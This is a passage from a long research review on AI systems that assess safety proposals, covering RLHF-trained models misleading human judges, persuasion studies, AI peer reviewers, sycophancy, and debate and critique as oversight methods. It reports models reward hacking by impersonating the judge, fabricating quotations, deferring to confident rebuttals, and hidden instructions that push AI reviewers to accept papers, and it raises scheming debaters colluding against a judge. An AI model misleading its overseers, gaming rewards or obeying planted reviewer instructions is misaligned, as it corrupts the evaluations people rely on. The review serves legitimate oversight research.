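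An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose an AI assessor approves half of all bad proposals, and a human who reads its reviews accepts 40% of those mistaken approvals. Then 20% of bad proposals get through. If more convincing reviews raise the human's acceptance rate to 65%, about 33% get through, even though the assessor's verdicts haven't changed. To get back to 20% with these more convincing reviews, the assessor would have to approve only about 31% of bad proposals.

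### Human judges and models trained for approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the training on human preferences described earlier. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers harder to spot. They used two small open models and two tasks with known answers. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

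Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers and had three minutes for each. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each. Correct judgements earned them more money. Nobody told them whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

The two versions of the reading task used different reward models. One imitated human judgements of answers to this kind of question. The other was trained on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

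| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed in any of the three versions. The false approval rate here is the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first version, judges of the trained model were wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two possible answers, which is worse than random guessing.

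The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so less effort doesn't explain the decline. Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers instead of a stand-in for approval. When those models were wrong, they misled people far less often.

The team then tried to detect the incorrect programs with a probe much like the one in the detector plan. The probe did little better than chance on the RLHF model, although a similar one had reached an AUROC of 0.993 on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. A detector that works on deliberately induced deception may therefore miss misleading output that nobody intended.

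### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, dispute these results. Based on the code, they argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting faults in the reward). When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

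One commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, rejects Wen's reply that the setup was realistic. Another used Fable 5 to look for bugs in the original code. Its output listed truncated inputs and some possible errors in the training algorithm, but the commenter hadn't checked these findings.

The programming result has a further weakness. The model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests, and the human judges mostly wrote simple tests of their own, about 2.4 per program in a pilot study. A model that learns to pass easy tests will almost inevitably get past such judges. Wen and colleagues defend the reward because it matched human verdicts nearly as well as a second human did (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63). The reward therefore imitates hurried judges fairly well, but the experiment doesn't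 show what happens with careful ones.

The 2024 figures are therefore best read as an example of what a badly specified reward can do, and are a poor basis for estimating how much RLHF affects current models.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some separate evidence by comparing a model before and after RLHF on four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. The advocate's review of the deception detector was mostly paltering. After RLHF, more than 80% of the model's responses received the top satisfaction score, and all four kinds became more common on the paper's Marketplace benchmark. But the comparison measures language, so it doesn't show that readers made worse decisions.

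Several groups have proposed remedies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out conditions under which preference data pushes a model towards agreement, and studies a way to reduce the effect. *RLHS* (2025) proposes adding simulated hindsight to training. Hindsight should help most where consequences are easy to predict, as with a bad purchase. The consequences of a laboratory trusting a detector in a future model would be harder to simulate.

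### More persuasive and less accurate

The largest studies of persuasion and accuracy concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with AI models, most of which had instructions to persuade the participant of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The team used a model, validated against professional fact-checkers, to rate the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims.

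The most persuasive strategy was to give people a lot of information. A prompt that told models to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told them to be as persuasive as possible. The information prompt also made the models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate with other prompts and 62% with the information prompt. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another.

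Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, prompt and training:

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that are inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation (approximate) | 0.9 | 6.6 |

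The last row is the product of the two above it. On these figures, a listener hears about three times as many accurate claims as usual and about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

The inaccurate claims don't seem to persuade people. One model became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive when the team told it to make information up. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims didn't add to persuasion once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims. The inaccuracies more likely arise because a model pushed to produce many supporting facts runs out of good ones.

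The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy isn't universal, either. Training two open models, one small and one large, to imitate successful conversations made the models' claims about 5 points more accurate but didn't make the models more persuasive. Choosing replies with a reward model that predicted persuasion raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2. In this comparison, accuracy fell only when the method selected directly for persuasion, which is what people worry approval training does.

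A second set of experiments used newer models and much stronger human opponents. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. After eight hours of coaching against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still about 4 points behind.

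The gap disappeared when the team slowed the AI to human speed and limited it to messages of human length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. This difference is weak evidence that accuracy is irrelevant, because there are only 13 data points and the two measures must be closely related.

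The evidence from the listeners is stronger. Their sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (correlation 0.05). Their feeling of having learned a lot was also linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

In a final experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. So the AI's advantage extends to decisions that cost people a small amount of money.

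### From policy debates to safety proposals

There are good reasons not to apply these numbers directly to safety proposals. Most of the political questions have no correct answer, so a ten-point shift is not a mistake in the way that approving an unsound experiment is. The participants were also members of the public who talked to a stranger for about 15 minutes, whereas a safety researcher knows the subject, can reread the proposal and can ask a colleague.

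Knowing more about an issue seems to help people resist AI persuasion, but only somewhat. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Even the second group were laypeople, so a specialist might resist much better. Time helps more, since the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the team contacted participants again five to ten months later. A laboratory that is slow to decide on a proposal could benefit from this, although rereading the review might renew the effect.

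The persuaders in these political studies were also told to persuade. A laboratory normally asks its assessor for an honest opinion, so the studies can't show how much advocacy its answer would contain.

The problem of volume probably does carry over, because a reader of a technical review can't check everything either. If a reader checked three claims at random and removed any that were false, a text from the most persuasive conditions would still contain about 5.7 inaccurate claims, based on the 2025 study's figures, compared with about 0.4 in an average text. A laboratory could ask for a short review that makes only the few claims the verdict depends on, and then check all of them. This is an inference from political conversations, but it would take little effort to try.

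### AI reviewers and fabricated papers

AI judges could be more resistant to persuasion than people because they read quickly, don't get tired and can in principle check every claim. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an extreme case. GPT-5 wrote papers on AI topics that reported experiments nobody had run and used presentation meant to impress. Three older OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then reviewed the papers.

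The team set the pass marks by having the same reviewers score 200 real conference submissions. With a pass mark that matched the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%, between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers passed, depending on how GPT-5 had presented the work. With a slightly lower pass mark, 49% to 82% passed. The fabricated papers therefore did at least as well as real ones, and often much better.

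These rates are partly due to the task, which was impossible with only the papers' text. The reviewers couldn't run code or inspect data, and an author who invents results can make them as consistent as necessary. People might have accepted many of the same papers, but the study had no human reviewers for comparison.

In its reviews, the o3 model raised integrity concerns about 26% to 51% of the papers, depending on the presentation, but it still gave accepting scores to 26% to 52% of the papers it had flagged. The other two models accepted flagged papers at even higher rates in some conditions, but they flagged so few papers that these rates mean little.

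Jiang and colleagues then gave the reviewers 50 real and 50 fabricated papers and told them to look for fabrication as part of each review. The share of papers that at least one reviewer flagged rose from 57% to 86%, but acceptances also rose, from 28% to 44%. o3 correctly distinguished fabricated papers from real ones 67% of the time, while the other two did no better than guessing. Similarly, GPT-5.4's review of the speech system in SoundnessBench identified an important omission but still rated the plan highly. Jiang and colleagues recommend that a flagged paper not pass unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. For safety proposals, this rule would prevent a serious objection from being overlooked because the rest of the review was approving.

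Persuasive language can also sway AI judges when the right answer is beyond dispute. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to incorrect solutions to maths problems. All 14 AI judges tested were susceptible and often gave the wrong solutions higher scores. GPT-4o was the most resistant, but its scores still rose by up to 4.2%. The effect persisted when the judge compared two solutions side by side.

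### The same paper in different words

Fabricated papers differ from real ones in substance as well as style. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the research the same and changed one thing at a time. They took 100 submissions to the 2025 ICLR conference, with 25 rejected papers and 25 from each of three grades of accepted papers. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 scored every version from 0 to 10.

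| What changed | Gemini 2.5 | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A note that the paper came from a leading laboratory | +0.21 | +0.29 |
| A note that it came from a little-known institution | −0.85 | −0.59 |
| Cautious wording of the main claims | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| Neutral wording | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Bold wording | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| A confident reply to the review, with no new evidence | +0.42 | +0.65 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that AI referees penalise caution but don't reward boldness. The Gemini 2.5 results fit this conclusion well, but GPT 5.1 lowered its score by almost the same amount for cautious and bold wording, so it may have penalised any strong departure from the original tone.

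A referee can also have a sensible reason to mark down hedged claims. Authors usually know more about their results than they put in the paper, so "may improve" can be a sign of weaker evidence. In this experiment, the hedges didn't indicate weaker evidence because the team had added them to unchanged results, but the referee had no way of knowing that.

Whatever its cause, this penalty is a problem for safety research, because a team that admits its detector may not work on unprompted lies could lose half a point for giving readers information they need for a realistic assessment. *Prestige over merit* (2025) likewise cites earlier work that found a bias against honest disclosure of limitations. Disclosure can also help a proposal, as when one of the models in *Tampered ML* preferred a flawed design because it disclosed its data leak. In both cases, the admission affected the verdict separately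 from the problem it described.

The choice of model may matter more than the wording. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared 12 AI reviewers with human ones and found that most overrated papers, some by as much as 2.4 points, while GPT-5.4 underrated them. At Agents4Science, a conference with AI authors and reviewers, three models scored the submissions using identical instructions. According to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), their average scores ranged from 2.30 for GPT-5 to 4.23 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose reviews also contained most of the examples of flattery. If the companies that make these models all train on human approval, that training doesn't push every model towards leniency.

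*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* also tested hidden text containing instructions to the AI reviewer. When the reviewer was a Gemini model or GPT-4o-mini, this text raised 65% to 76% of low-scoring papers above the acceptance threshold. The GPT-5 family was much more resistant. Hidden instructions give the reviewer no argument to weigh, so they are more a security problem than a failure of judgement. A laboratory would still have to rule them out before trusting an AI reviewer's approval.

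### Deferring to the user

The last row of Wang and colleagues' table shows sycophancy. After a confident reply with no evidence, 81% of papers got a higher score and none got a lower one. The effect was about as large for rejected papers as for the best accepted ones.

Some of this may come from how models respond to any objection. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that just asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers. The question contains no information about the answer, but people tend to ask it when they suspect a mistake, and a model may have learned this.

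A model is sometimes right to change its answer. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Fanous and colleagues in which models gave way in 58% of cases when challenged, but went from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 15%. An assessor that never changed its mind would be useless in a discussion. A good assessor should move further for a good objection than for an empty one, but the rebuttal experiment didn't test this because it included no good objections. *ReviewerToo* (2025) provides partial evidence on this question. Its AI reviewers performed worse after rebuttal rounds than before, possibly because they deferred too much to the authors. If rebuttals had mostly supplied useful corrections, performance should have improved.

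Models also respond to opinions that users state at the start. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Training on such ratings sometimes made models less truthful. The same summary describes models that endorsed either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose perspective they were given.

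For safety proposals, the most useful experiment would change only whether the request says the plan was written by the user, a colleague or a rival group. A search found no such experiment. The closest is the note about institutions in the table, which changed scores by up to 0.85 points but didn't identify the user as the author. The rebuttal results give some reason to expect that models will judge a plan more kindly when its author asks, though a model might also treat the author's request as an invitation to be critical. Until someone runs the test, a laboratory can leave authorship out of the request and record the first verdict before the proposers reply.

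### Preference for AI-written text

An assessor could also favour writing that resembles its own. In the physics study described earlier, AI reviewers scored AI-written plans about a point higher than human-written ones. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found a similar preference for AI-written papers in a simulated review process with several models as reviewers.

To see whether the AI-written papers were simply better, that study asked people to compare the 15 pairs where the AI reviewers' scores differed most. People chose the human-written paper 56.7% of the time and the AI-written one 33.3% of the time. These percentages fit 17 and 10 out of 30 judgements, a split that chance could easily produce. Choosing the most extreme pairs also makes the AI reviewers look worse than they would on typical ones. The check is still informative, because if the AI reviewers had been right about these pairs, people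 should have clearly preferred the AI-written papers.

Neither the physics study nor Bansal and colleagues found that models prefer their own work, which is different from preferring AI-written text in general. If models from different companies share a preference for AI-written text, replacing the assessor with another company's model won't remove the bias.

None of these comparisons holds content fixed, so AI-written plans could differ from human ones in content, such as by listing more baselines, as well as in style. A cleaner test would be to have a model rewrite human proposals without changing the design, and then to score both versions.

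### The same model as advocate and evaluator

The political experiments tested models told to persuade, while SoundnessBench tested models told to judge. A direct comparison would give the same model the same proposals under both instructions. A search found no study that does this and scores the results for accuracy.

The experiment closest to assessing safety proposals is in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026). One of its questions is whether mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is a promising research direction. In one condition, a model advocates for the answer it thinks is best and presents the strongest case for both sides. In the others, it argues for an assigned answer regardless of its own view, at one of three levels of aggressiveness. A separate AI judge, which isn't told the condition, scores 20 responses of each kind for manipulation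 from 0 to 100.

The design usefully separates the model's own view from its assigned position. But the question has no agreed answer, so the scores can't be used to tell which text would leave a reader with a more accurate belief. An author who is honestly mistaken can also mislead readers without manipulating them. And even in the fair condition, the model is asked to advocate for something, so the experiment has no condition in which the model only evaluates.

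Asking a model for balance wouldn't necessarily produce a realistic assessment. *When Roles Fail* (2026) assigns critical, balanced and charitable roles to models that analyse political statements. A model in the balanced role takes no position on a statement's content and assesses only whether the statement is verifiable. A safety assessor in that role would never report that a proposed lie detector probably won't catch unprompted lies, although this may be what the lab most needs to know.

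When a model is told to argue for a position, its text may still contain some information about its own opinion. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. A laboratory could therefore have a model argue for a proposal and then against it, and compare how persuasive the two texts are. At best this would recover the model's own opinion, but in SoundnessBench the models' opinions of unsound proposals were usually too favourable.

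A direct test could use proposals with known flaws. One model would write a case for each proposal and, separately, an assessment of it. Different readers would see one text or the other and decide whether to approve the proposal. The difference in false approval rates between the two groups would measure the harm done by the instruction to persuade. A third group would read only the proposals, to test whether the assessments help at all.

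## Experiments with debate and critique

A one-sided case can mislead readers because nobody answers it. In a debate, a laboratory has two AI systems argue opposite sides and lets a judge decide, instead of asking one system for a balanced review. The judge's verdict might be a realistic assessment, even though neither side's text is.

### How debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. It has four steps:

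1. The laboratory picks a question with two possible answers and gives one answer to each of two equally capable AI systems, often copies of the same model.
2. The systems argue for several rounds, and each can attack what the other wrote earlier.
3. A judge, who can be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks an answer.
4. If the laboratory is using debate for training, the winner gets a reward at the loser's expense, so arguments like the winner's become more likely.

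Debate assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an opponent can point to the flaw. If a win earns 1, a loss earns 0, and the judge picks the right side with probability p, then arguing for the truth earns p on average and arguing for the falsehood earns 1 − p. Training favors honesty if p is 0.7. But if the judge's biases lower p to 0.4 on some kind of question, training favors falsehood there, even if the judge is usually right on other questions.

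Experiments often compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for a single answer and the judge may question it. Researchers usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to the everyday situation of deciding whether to accept one model's answer. A laboratory that asks a single AI assessor for its verdict is in much the same position.

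### A debate about the deception detector

Suppose two systems debate whether the laboratory's probe would catch most unprompted lies in the larger model. The debater for "yes" cites Kumar's near-perfect AUROCs. The debater for "no" answers that the probe also flagged the many "deceptive" examples in which the model had told the truth. A judge who knows little about probes can check this by reading a few examples. The first debater replies that probes trained on varied styles did well on new styles. Its opponent points out that the plan still has no test on unprompted lies.

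The judge couldn't have answered the original question alone but can check these smaller points, although checking them only shows whether the evidence supports the claim. Without that test, neither debater can show what would happen, and a judge who has to choose may treat a weak argument for "yes" as proof of "no". The laboratory would do better to have the systems debate whether the planned experiments could establish the claim.

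### Debates about a hidden text

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story but the judge couldn't. A tool checked whether the debaters' quotations were genuine. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second step picked the most persuasive one.

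| Judge's accuracy | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants, who argue unopposed, became more persuasive. Selecting more persuasive arguments helped the correct side more in debates and the incorrect side more in consultancy. The effect of persuasive skill on judges' accuracy can therefore depend on whether someone argues back.

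Human judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. When Khan and colleagues kept only the debate verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of them.

The design made the debaters' task fairly easy, because a single genuine quotation could decide the question. Khan and colleagues warn that without the quotation tool, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. A safety proposal usually has no such hidden text, since the judge can read all of it. But the method may suit cases where the evidence is thousands of pages of experimental logs that only the AI systems have time to read.

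### When the judge can see everything

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested questions where the judge has all the information but less skill than the debaters. They used nine sets of two-choice questions on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

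Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but it did not always beat judges answering without help. When the text was hidden from judges, debate helped all but the weakest judge, though judges did best when they could read the text themselves. On text questions with nothing hidden, debate gave the two middling judges a small advantage or none, and the weakest and strongest judges did better alone.

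Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, that answer was right 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed would score 84% while approving every wrong answer. The consultant convinced the actual judges about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When it faced an opponent, judges caught many more of its wrong answers and accepted slightly fewer of its right ones, a trade that a laboratory deciding whether a system is safe would usually accept.

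Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when an opponent helps the judge. One model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Debate beat consultancy for three of five pairs of debater and judge. In those three, it cut the judge's false approval rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often the judge rejected correct answers.

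The other two pairs gained nothing. Their critics were no better than their judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their judges checked less when there was a critic. In one pair, the judge checked the answer itself in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16 to 31% under debate. It tended to summarise the critic's disagreement instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate needs both a critic that can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge and a judge that checks the critic's claims. With only five pairs, this is a plausible hypothesis. The two conditions always failed together, so the experiment can't show whether each one matters on its own.

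### Judges who already have an opinion

Experts often have firm opinions about a safety proposal before they read any review of it. Two studies tested debate on people with strong or mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose scientific and technological developments that few people know about, and balanced their groups so that about half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic.

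| Judges' accuracy | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, about half of the judges who began with the right answer changed their minds after a consultant argued against it. Judges had a better Brier score in debate (0.231) than in consultancy (0.335). Always stating 50% confidence would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that in debate and worse in consultancy.

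Carro and colleagues' 16-point improvement is weaker evidence than it looks. The judges started below chance, so random guessing after the debate would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. Their final accuracy of about 58% fits 53 right answers from 92 people, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65%. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

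Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of three AI judges discuss their verdicts. When all three were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority abandoned a right answer 26% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time. In panels of different models, a judge in the minority abandoned a right answer 19% of the time and a wrong one 26% of the time. So discussion can make a panel of copies less accurate, and copies also tend to share errors.

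The evidence on debate's central assumption is mixed too. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the side arguing for the right answer had an advantage, which grew as debaters became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues also found an advantage in 2024, but it didn't clearly grow as debaters became more persuasive on questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), true claims had less of an advantage when an AI system argued for them than when a person did. Listeners with little confidence in their own answer found true and false claims equally persuasive. That study tested persuasion without an opponent, so debate might restore some of the advantage.

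### Training systems to win debates

These experiments mostly used models not trained to win debates, but the original proposal was to train models on the judge's verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), using competition-style mathematics problems. A model wrote solutions, a copy of it criticised them, and a weaker model judged. They used the correct answers only to measure results.

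For comparison, they trained the same model on the judge's approval without a critic. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained them. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

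This is the most direct evidence that an opponent can counter the pressure towards persuasive errors. However, the critic learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer critiques. The team prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words. Even then, the critic rarely conceded that a solution was right, although its prompt told it to confirm correct ones. With a weaker judge, it made up quotations.

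Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. A word limit is a serious drawback in debates about safety proposals, since explaining why ten studies share a hidden assumption could take much more than 150 words.

Debate may also become less reliable as the debaters get further ahead of the judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate succeeded most often for a given skill gap, but all four games succeeded less often as the gap grew. The experiments assumed that both debaters try to win, but two copies of a scheming model might cooperate against the judge.

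### Critique without a debate

A laboratory may not need a full debate. In Elasky and colleagues' study, for the three pairs that benefited from debate, judges who saw only the opening positions reached the same verdict as in a full debate 94 to 99% of the time. Judging from opening positions alone is close to critique, in which one model lists flaws and a person or another model decides which ones matter.

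In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues found that people noticed more flaws in model-written summaries when they could read a model's critiques. The biggest increase was in minor flaws, but people also found a greater number of serious flaws.

OpenAI later trained CriticGPT to find mistakes in code. According to *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), both CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT caught many more planted bugs than paid human reviewers did. The reviewers took a median of 50 minutes per task but sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, so they don't represent the best human performance.

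Elasky and colleagues note that critics also invent problems. Counting the planted bugs a critic catches doesn't measure this, because a critic that complained about every line would catch them all.

Missed flaws and false complaints trade off against each other. Suppose a judge approves every proposal unless a critic raises a serious complaint, and the critic finds a real flaw in 80% of bad proposals but invents one in 30% of good proposals.

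| How the judge treats complaints | False approval rate | Recall on good proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them all | 100% | 100% |
| Accepts them all | 20% | 70% |
| Accepts 90% of real ones and a third of invented ones | 28% | 90% |

The judge in the last row passes a few more bad proposals than the judge who accepts every critique, but rejects far fewer good ones. This only works if the judge can tell real flaws from invented ones, which isn't guaranteed. Claude Opus 4, for example, gave a score of 0.9 to a critique that experts had scored near zero.

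Asking for a longer list of flaws makes the judge's task harder. If each complaint about a good proposal has an independent 5% chance of being wrong but convincing, a judge who sees one complaint will reject 5% of good proposals, and a judge who sees ten will reject about 40%. That error rate might be acceptable for a deployment decision, where a missed flaw could be disastrous, but a laboratory choosing which studies to run would lose too many good ideas.

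The critic's training also matters. Elasky and colleagues' critics could agree with an answer, and their errors were mostly failures to object. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026 received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one, which gave it an incentive to object to everything. An alternative is to reward the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried this using the correct answers, but the critic learned only slowly to convince the judge of the truth.

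### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An opponent doesn't help if it can't find the flaw in an argument. In what researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem, one debater breaks a claim into many steps, one of which is false, and neither debater can find the false step with a practical amount of computation.

Suppose a case for deploying a model depends on all 100 of its steps, and one of them is false. The opponent may be fairly sure that something is wrong, but if it can attack only one step and has to guess, it has a 1% chance of choosing the false one. If it chooses any other step, the judge finds nothing wrong with that step and approves the case.

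*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the opponent an easier task. One system, the prover, breaks the claim into steps. Its opponent, the estimator, only has to state how likely each step is to be true, not find the false one. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step.

In the example, the estimator can give every step a 99% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is

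0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

so the case is no longer convincing. The prover can't defend it by picking out the steps that deserve a higher number, because it doesn't know which one is false either.

The protocol's guarantee requires the conclusion to be stable, meaning that tiny changes in the estimates don't overturn it. The example isn't stable, since raising each estimate from 99% to 99.9% raises the result from 37% to about 90%. The protocol is therefore a poor fit for a safety argument in which many nearly certain steps must all hold. It might work better for one with several independent safeguards. The guarantee is also a mathematical result that assumes ideal players, and trained models may not play that way.

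### Weighing the evidence as a whole

Some verdicts, such as an overall safety assessment, may not depend on any single step or piece of evidence that a debater could attack. A judge can accept each fact and still give it the wrong weight.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested debate on detective stories. One AI system accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, using the same facts. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments, for example by adding jargon, extra length or logical fallacies. Across 369 human judges, the rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right.

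The experiment used only four stories, and the team kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge. They also left the other side's text unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the new fallacies. The experiment shows that people can still be swayed by rhetoric when they read both sides, but it may overstate how much rhetoric would sway them in a live debate.

When a question has no agreed answer, there's no label to show whether debate helped. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* used subjective questions and found that models preferred to defend views that matched the judge's described persona rather than their own views. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker also had a significant advantage. If a laboratory uses debate to judge whether interpretability is a promising field, the verdict may depend more on the judge and the speaking order than on the field. The debate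 could still help separate factual disagreements from differences in priorities.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines how a developer could argue that a system is safe because debate trained it to be honest. The argument depends on debate rewarding the right answers, and on assumptions about how training converges and about obfuscated arguments. The sketch leaves open whether debate works when the debaters have limited computing power.

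It focuses on low-stakes uses, where a few bad actions can't cause extreme harm by themselves. An assistant that reviews hundreds of early research plans might qualify, since people can correct occasional mistakes. A decision to deploy a dangerous system doesn't qualify, because one wrong verdict could cause extreme harm.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment researchers for tending to present a safety case as a justification after development, whereas established safety-critical industries use one throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. A safety case that starts from the conclusion that a system is safe has the same weakness as consultancy, unless somebody is assigned to argue against it.

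None of these papers tests debate or critique on real safety proposals. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic could expose a hidden confound in an experiment or an unstated causal assumption in a scientific proposal, but they present this as an untested hypothesis. The paired proposals in *Tampered ML* would suit a first test, because researchers could check whether a critic misses the planted flaw in one version or invents a flaw in the other.

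## AI reviewers at work in peer review and safety research

In the experiments described so far, researchers could compare an AI system's verdicts with known answers or expert ratings. In everyday use there is usually nothing to compare them with, so the evidence comes from surveys, later decisions and users' reports. Much of this evidence comes from machine-learning conferences, which receive far more papers than their reviewers can read carefully.

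### Feedback on reviews at ICLR 2025

The best-controlled evidence comes from a randomised trial in which an AI system commented on people's reviews rather than on the papers. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) divided 44,831 ICLR 2025 reviews into two nearly equal groups. In one group, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 read each review alongside the paper and looked for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It then sent the reviewer private suggestions, usually three or four, which the reviewer could ignore.

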